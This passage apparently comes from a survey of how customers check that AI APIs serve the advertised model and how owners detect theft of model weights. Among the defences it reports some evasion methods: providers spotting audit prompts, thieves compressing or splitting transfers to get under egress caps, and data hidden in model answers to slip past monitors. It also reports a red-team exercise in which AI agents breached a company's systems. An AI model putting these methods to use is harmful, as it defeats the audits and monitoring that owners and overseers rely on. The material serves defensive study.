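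In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Eleven failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Each test cost at most $0.93. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this, and the code and data are public.

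Failing the test does not prove that a service used different weights. The answers from Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but they were also less varied than they should have been, which a different temperature setting could explain.

### Audits of resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

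On endpoints whose real model the researchers knew, LLMmap had a false-alarm rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing had a false-alarm rate of 4.67% and missed 18.67%. LLMmap's errors are therefore too rare to explain why eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. Saving money doesn't explain all eleven failures either, because four of those endpoints matched a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

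A service can pass the test and still perform much worse than the original. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, yet they answered only about 37% of MedQA's medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The similar drops suggest a common supplier or setting, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten gateways, which sell many companies' models through one API. They trained a classifier to recognise each model from features of its answers, such as the number of reasoning steps. It recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%, and at three it was below 50%. Hidden instructions or different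 settings could also make the classifier misidentify answers, so these figures don't measure the share of answers that came from GPT-5.

### Services that replace only some answers

If a service uses a different model for one answer in ten, most of any sample is still genuine, so *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) looks for the few substituted answers. The tester runs the advertised model locally and calculates how improbable each returned answer is, compared with what that model would normally write. Honest providers use different temperatures, repetition penalties and default instructions, which shift all the answers together. The method therefore fits one temperature to the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable.

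The researchers ran the advertised model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the number of odd answers that honest batches exceeded at most 5% of the time, and they took the highest of these numbers as the threshold. The threshold allowed five to eight odd answers in 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

A test of 200 requests cost less than $0.16, plus a few minutes on a GPU. On real services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 endpoints. This assumes the endpoints were honest, which the researchers judged from the providers' documentation and a short probe. When they mixed in 10% of answers from another model, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations. Model equality testing, calibrated on the same configurations, detected none of the 10% mixtures they tried it on.

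The method did worst when the substitute was a closely related model, the previous version of Qwen, served from its developer's own platform. With long answers, it caught at most 7% of cases, even when a quarter of the answers were replaced. In 79% to 99% of tests, it also flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions.

Estimates of how many answers a service replaces are rough. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an estimate of 53% in one test where the service had replaced every answer.

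### Watching for changes over time

Customers can't check a closed model against published weights, but they can compare a service's current replies with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for one-token prompts to which a model has two almost equally likely replies. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the token with the highest logit, rounding makes the reply alternate between the two. A slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the reply stops alternating.

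Monitoring 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these changes occurred because the company had redirected an old Mistral model to a newer one. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. This monitoring can't show whether a service ran the right model to begin with, or whether a change was harmful.

### Why honest runs differ

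A tester who reruns a prompt on their own copy of an open model at temperature zero often gets a different answer from the remote service's, even when both run the model correctly. Rounding is again the cause, because its effect depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, since each 4 is lost in rounding, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010.

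The order depends on the type of GPU, the software, how many GPUs share the model and how many other requests the server is handling. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the output may then differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

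Special software can make a given machine produce identical results every time, but providers use different machines and programs. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared five programs for running models and, according to Mei and colleagues, showed that the program can change the output even when the weights and settings stay the same.

A verifier therefore has to decide how much difference is normal. Verifiers usually run the correct model on several acceptable set-ups, measure how much the results differ, and choose a threshold that only a small share of honest batches exceed, such as 1%. Including more set-ups makes honest providers less likely to fail, but it also makes small changes harder to detect. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a legitimate program differed from their reference about as much as a deliberately compressed cache did. They left that program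 out of their main comparison, so a provider that used it might have failed. The threshold therefore depends partly on which differences the customer will accept.

### Checks that need the provider's help

A provider can make checking much more reliable by supplying evidence with its answers. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider takes the model's last hidden state once every 32 tokens and packs its 128 largest values into a 258-byte record. The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the weights and compares the values. This is faster than generating the answer, because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

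The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size. Honest runs on different GPUs and software had at most 28 mismatches. Hidden instructions caused at least 67, and a different model caused at least 125. Ong and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing these results, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be on new data, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. The gap between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations was much narrower.

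TOPLOC shows that the advertised model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the answer with a cheap model and then run that answer once through the advertised model to produce the records that TOPLOC checks.

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, checks the choice of each token. Many programs sample a token by adding random noise to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same noise. Suppose "red" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, while "blue" has a logit of 1.9 and noise of 0.5. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so both sides should choose "blue", and small rounding differences won't change that. If the provider returned "red", the verifier records a gap of 0.3.

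In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. On the hardest of three models, with false alarms limited to 1%, the method reliably detected 4-bit quantisation after about 1,000 tokens and a compressed cache after 10,000. The standard version did not detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

Customers can already spot-check open models this way at temperature zero, because no seed is needed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three providers' answers differed more, but two used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference.

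Both methods require the verifier to hold the weights, which rules out most customers of closed models. Cryptographic proofs remove this requirement. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then sends each answer with a proof that it was computed using those weights. The table compares TOPLOC and Token-DiFR with zkLLM, a proof system from 2024. Its times are for Llama 2 7B and come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

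| Method | Cost | False alarms | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token, plus the verifier's rerun | None in its tests | The verifier's weights, and that the advertised model wrote the text |
| Token-DiFR | No extra work for the provider, plus the verifier's rerun | 1%, set by the threshold | The verifier's weights and its copy of the sampling program |
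| zkLLM | 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 to check it | None if the provider uses exactly the proof's arithmetic | The cryptography, and that the commitment belongs to the advertised model |

Ong and colleagues list zkLLM as rejecting every honest answer when ordinary GPU rounding differences are present. Proofs are also far too slow for a chat service, though some estimates exaggerate how slow they are. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, which assumes a separate proof for every token. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, needed 131 seconds to cover 512 tokens at once with a model of that size.

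The 2026 paper that timed zkLLM also proposes a much faster check. The provider commits to all the model's internal values with a hash tree, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds, but the security depends both on cryptography and on different models having clearly different internal values. Each check also reveals some of the weights, which the owner of a closed model may not accept. Hardware attestation keeps the weights private with much less overhead, but the customer has to trust the chip maker and the people with access to the servers.

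### Narrow changes and recognisable tests

Like an operator's own test prompts, a customer's prompts can miss a change confined to one subject. Broad changes are easier to find because they also affect the model's output on other subjects. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B further on programming and detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia text. Chauvin and colleagues' near-tied prompts are even more sensitive. After a single step of further training, their method scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

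A dishonest provider may also recognise a test and run the correct model only for that test. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that providers can escape detection by recognising benchmarks or substituting models at random. Sending one prompt ten times, or sending single-token prompts, could reveal a test because it looks unlike ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a provider could serve the correct model only at temperature zero, where checking is easiest.

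Testing the customer's ordinary requests is safer. *API-TAIL* needs only one answer to each, and Token-DiFR can check old answers if the provider supports shared seeds for all its traffic. But if the provider replaced one answer in a hundred, a sample of 200 would contain only about two replaced answers, and *API-TAIL* tolerates at least five odd ones. Replacing so few would save a provider little money, but it might be enough for an attacker who wants to mislead one customer.

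## Detecting the theft of weight files

Copying a weight file doesn't change its digest, so an owner who suspects theft has to look for traces of the copying. If there are none, the owner may still recognise the weights when they turn up in someone else's model.

### What a thief leaves behind

A thief normally has to read the weight file, decrypt it, prepare it for transfer and send it out. Each step can leave a record, but every kind of record has gaps.

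| Trace | What looks suspicious | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reads of storage | A full read by a machine that doesn't run the model | Copying from a server's memory |
| Use of keys and credentials | A request for the decryption key with no matching job | A thief on a server that is entitled to the key |
| Processes | A compression program on a server that only answers customers | Malicious code inside an approved program |
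| Egress | A long upload to an unfamiliar address | A disk in someone's bag, or data hidden in the model's answers |

Most full reads of a weight file are innocent. If 50 servers load a 140 GB model after an update, the storage system records 50 full reads. A 51st read by an engineer's laptop stands out, but an intruder who controls one of the 50 servers can wait for it to load the weights and then copy them from memory. Combining storage and network records helps, because a full read at 2 a.m. is more worrying if the same machine then sends 35 GB to a new address.

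An intruder may also delete the records. In its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND recommends a log that programs can add to but not edit. Against more capable attackers, it recommends sending the log over a one-way link to a separate network.

Colleagues sometimes notice a theft before any software does. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, though the figure leaves out thieves who were never caught.

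### Fewer ways to reach the weights

Restricting access prevents some thefts and makes others easier to spot. If 500 engineers can read the weights from any machine, an unusual read is hard to tell from a normal one. RAND advises companies to keep the weights in a few central places and have staff use them through narrow interfaces that don't expose the files. It suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights. Some of the experts it interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless very few people have access, while others thought deep cuts in access were unnecessary or impractical.

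Requiring two people to approve access to the weights creates a record of who wanted access and why, so any access without a matching approval is suspicious. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission soon expires. A thief with one employee's credentials would still have to deceive the approver. The system is weaker against an employee who has a good reason for access and then misuses it.

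Encrypting a weight file lets the owner monitor requests for the key as well as access to the file. An encrypted copy is useless without the key, which the owner can keep in a separate system that records every request. One proposed standard, OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, locks weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

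An owner can also plant a decoy, such as a fake weight file on a poorly protected server. Opening the file triggers an alarm, and false alarms should be rare because nobody has a legitimate reason to open it. Anthropic uses decoys, but RAND reports that many experts consider them ineffective. An intruder who knows where the real weights are doesn't need to open a fake file.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

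Weight files are so large that a cap on outgoing data can greatly slow a theft. A 140 GB file takes about 4 hours to send at 10 MB per second and 16 days at 100 KB per second. RAND gives 400 KB per hour as an example limit for a server on which researchers can run their own code. At that rate, the transfer would take 40 years.

A cap doesn't detect the theft, but it gives the owner more time to do so. The right level depends on how long an intrusion might go unnoticed:

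highest safe rate = size of the smallest useful copy / time needed to detect and stop the theft

If the thief needs all 140 GB, the cap should be below 54 KB per second to give the owner the 30 days it needs. But a thief can compress the weights first. RAND advises owners to assume that four bits per weight are enough, and that part of a model may be useful without the rest. It recommends treating the useful size as no more than a tenth of the full size.

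| What the thief sends | Size | At 10 MB per second | At 100 KB per second | At 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 140 GB | 3.9 hours | 16 days | 40 years |
| A four-bit copy | 35 GB | 58 minutes | 4 days | 10 years |
| A tenth of the full size | 14 GB | 23 minutes | 1.6 days | 4 years |

With a 14 GB copy, the highest safe rate over 30 days falls to about 5 KB per second. A thief can also use slower compression methods than a company that runs the model every day, because the thief unpacks the file only once. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) therefore studies ways to make weights harder to compress, along with limits on uploads and on transfers between a company's own systems.

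A thief can evade an alarm that detects only large uploads by splitting the transfer. Sending 1 GB a day, the thief can move the four-bit copy in five weeks without triggering an alarm set at 5 GB a day. Twenty servers that each send 100 KB per second could move it in about five hours, so the cap has to cover all routes combined.

Small data allowances add up quickly across accounts. RAND suggests that approved researchers might each send out 1 GB a month, with a limit of, for example, 50 accounts. At that rate, one account would take 83 years to send out a 1-terabyte model, but 50 accounts together would take 20 months. They could send out 60% of the model in a year, although RAND's example of a safe total for the same kind of access is less than 1%.

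The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about rate limits, which some considered extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others considered ineffective and very disruptive. Anthropic introduced preliminary egress limits in May 2025 and expected to tighten them until it would be very difficult to steal the weights unnoticed. It said the work had already helped it understand how data left its systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) cites Anthropic as using egress limits to give "strong guarantees", but Anthropic claimed less for its first version.

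### Weights hidden in answers

Even a server with a strict cap has to send answers to customers, and an intruder who controls the server could hide data in those answers by choosing between equally suitable words, such as "big" for 0 and "large" for 1. To catch this, the operator can rerun answers on a trusted machine and check whether the model would have chosen the same words, much as Token-DiFR does for customers. *Verifying LLM Inference* also recommends blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer an incoming request.

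*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a running score, called an e-process, that rises as evidence of hidden data accumulates. The operator can check it after every answer. If the alarm is set at 100, an honest server has at most a 1% chance of ever triggering it. In tests on four models, the method quickly caught every simulated attacker who ignored the random seed that determines an honest server's choice of words. Some attackers who used the seed escaped detection for 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token.

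At 0.03 bits per token, sending the 35 GB copy would take about 9 trillion tokens, while sending a 256-bit decryption key would take only about 8,500. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights would need only the key, so this kind of monitoring protects large files much better than it protects keys.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary that companies and researchers use for weight security comes from RAND's report. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the attackers it should stop. Each level builds on the measures in the level below.

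| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access records |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Narrow interfaces, approval by several people, decoys |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits built into hardware, logs that nobody can edit |
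| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in public use |

RAND wrote in 2024 that security level 5 (SL5) was not yet possible. The experts it consulted largely agreed on the first two levels but not on the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore based on expert judgement rather than measured success rates.

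Later work builds on them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in 2026, sets out requirements for data centres at the highest level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the research ideas behind AI models. These ideas are harder to guard than weights because an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation, which a bandwidth limit would not slow.

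It is hard to tell which level any laboratory has reached because, as Lisa Thiergart points out in the talk *Security*, this information isn't public. Thiergart also says that some weights are still on researchers' own machines and laptops, which would fall short of SL2.

Anthropic gives more detail than most. In May 2025 it reported more than 100 new security controls and said that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks. The controls are meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically target Anthropic or employees who can get access to systems that process the weights. Those employees are among the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic says outside auditors made important suggestions about an early design, but its report doesn't describe the suggestions.

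### Known leaks and intrusions

Both leaks that RAND counted began with people who had permission to use the weights. Meta shared LLaMA with approved researchers in early 2023, and copies were soon circulating online. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models, which became known as Miqu-70B. Monitoring outbound traffic from Meta's or Mistral's own servers would not have revealed either leak, because the files had left with permission. A developer can prepare for such leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, so that it can trace a leaked file to the recipient.

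In October 2026, AI agents run by researchers at the security company Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). The agents reached meeting notes, pay details and internal messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said the agents did not reach any model weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The intrusion affected sales, personnel and IT systems, so it provides little evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights.

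The lack of other public cases doesn't show that thefts are rare, because owners may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet. If companies detected half of all thefts and disclosed a fifth of those, each theft would have a 10% chance of becoming public, and five thefts would have a 59% chance of all staying secret. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

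The lack of reported thefts is better evidence that nobody has publicly released a leading company's secret weights than that nobody has stolen them. Thousands of people would probably try a publicly released model, and some would recognise it. A government or company that stole weights for its own use would have good reason to hide them.

### Recognising weights in another model

An owner who can get the suspect model's weights can compare them with the original's. Further training can change every weight and therefore the digest, but the two models usually remain much more alike than models trained separately.

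*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether two models began training from unrelated random weights. The method relies on the order of neurons in a layer being arbitrary, since shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. There is no reason for similar neurons to be in the same positions in two separately trained models, but a model made by further training keeps the original's order.

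One test for stolen weights pairs each neuron in one model with a similar neuron in the other, then checks whether the pairs are in matching positions. In a layer of ten neurons, two unrelated models would match in every position only about once in 3.6 million comparisons. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so even a partial match can be very strong evidence that the models are related.

Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture (210 pairs). It found all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The false-alarm rate can be derived mathematically, provided that training treats all neurons in a layer alike. With a threshold of 1%, the test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, so an owner who screens many models needs a much stricter threshold.

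A thief can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons after further training. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first matches up the corresponding neurons, so it withstands shuffling and some changes to the architecture. It gave values close to zero for every related pair they tried and behaved as expected on 141 unrelated pairs. But the second test has no mathematical guarantee, and 141 pairs are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate, because even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 2%.

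A positive result shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether anyone stole anything. For example, the researchers confirmed that Mistral's leaked Miqu-70B came from Llama 2 70B, which Meta had made available for others to build on.

Some other methods can lead to false accusations. HuRef computes a model's fingerprint from its weights and a chosen input. *SELF* (2025) describes how an accuser could choose inputs that make the unrelated models Qwen1.5-7B and Llama 2 7B look very similar. Models with the same architecture may also develop similar patterns without copying, according to research cited in *Who Built This Model?* (2026). A fair comparison therefore needs the same safeguards as a watermark test.

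None of these tests can identify a surrogate that learned only from the victim's answers, because it started from different weights. If the suspect model is available only through an API, the owner has to rely on its answers, including any provenance signal they contain.

### The Pangu dispute

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) accused Huawei in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* of basing its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B while claiming to have trained it from scratch. Alibaba had published the Qwen weights, so the accusation was of undisclosed copying rather than a break-in. Huawei denied it.

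The method measures how widely the weights vary in each of four tables in every layer's attention component, which gives four curves that run from the first layer to the last. It then compares the shapes of two models' curves, and a correlation of 1 means that the shapes are identical. Pangu's correlations with Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

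Yoon and colleagues also checked models with a known history. The curves of a Llama model hardly changed after NVIDIA trained it further. They also stayed similar when Qwen's developers converted a small model to a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Huawei allegedly did this kind of conversion.

The match is close enough to need an explanation, but Yoon and colleagues did not establish a false-alarm rate. Some pairs of Qwen models scored as high as 0.9, not far below the Pangu result. The spread of the weights may also change gradually from layer to layer, and two smooth curves can have similar shapes by chance. Twelve models are too few to show how often this happens.

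*modelDNA* (2026), a tool that checks how models are related, uses the same measurement as its main signal, together with other tests. But it takes its typical scores for related and unrelated models from Yoon and colleagues, so its use of the method doesn't independently confirm the accusation.

Zhu and colleagues' second test would provide stronger evidence because it compares individual neurons and works on models with different architectures. Huawei has published Pangu's weights, so outsiders could run it. Huawei could also release weights saved early in training, which would help show whether Pangu started from random weights or from Qwen's.
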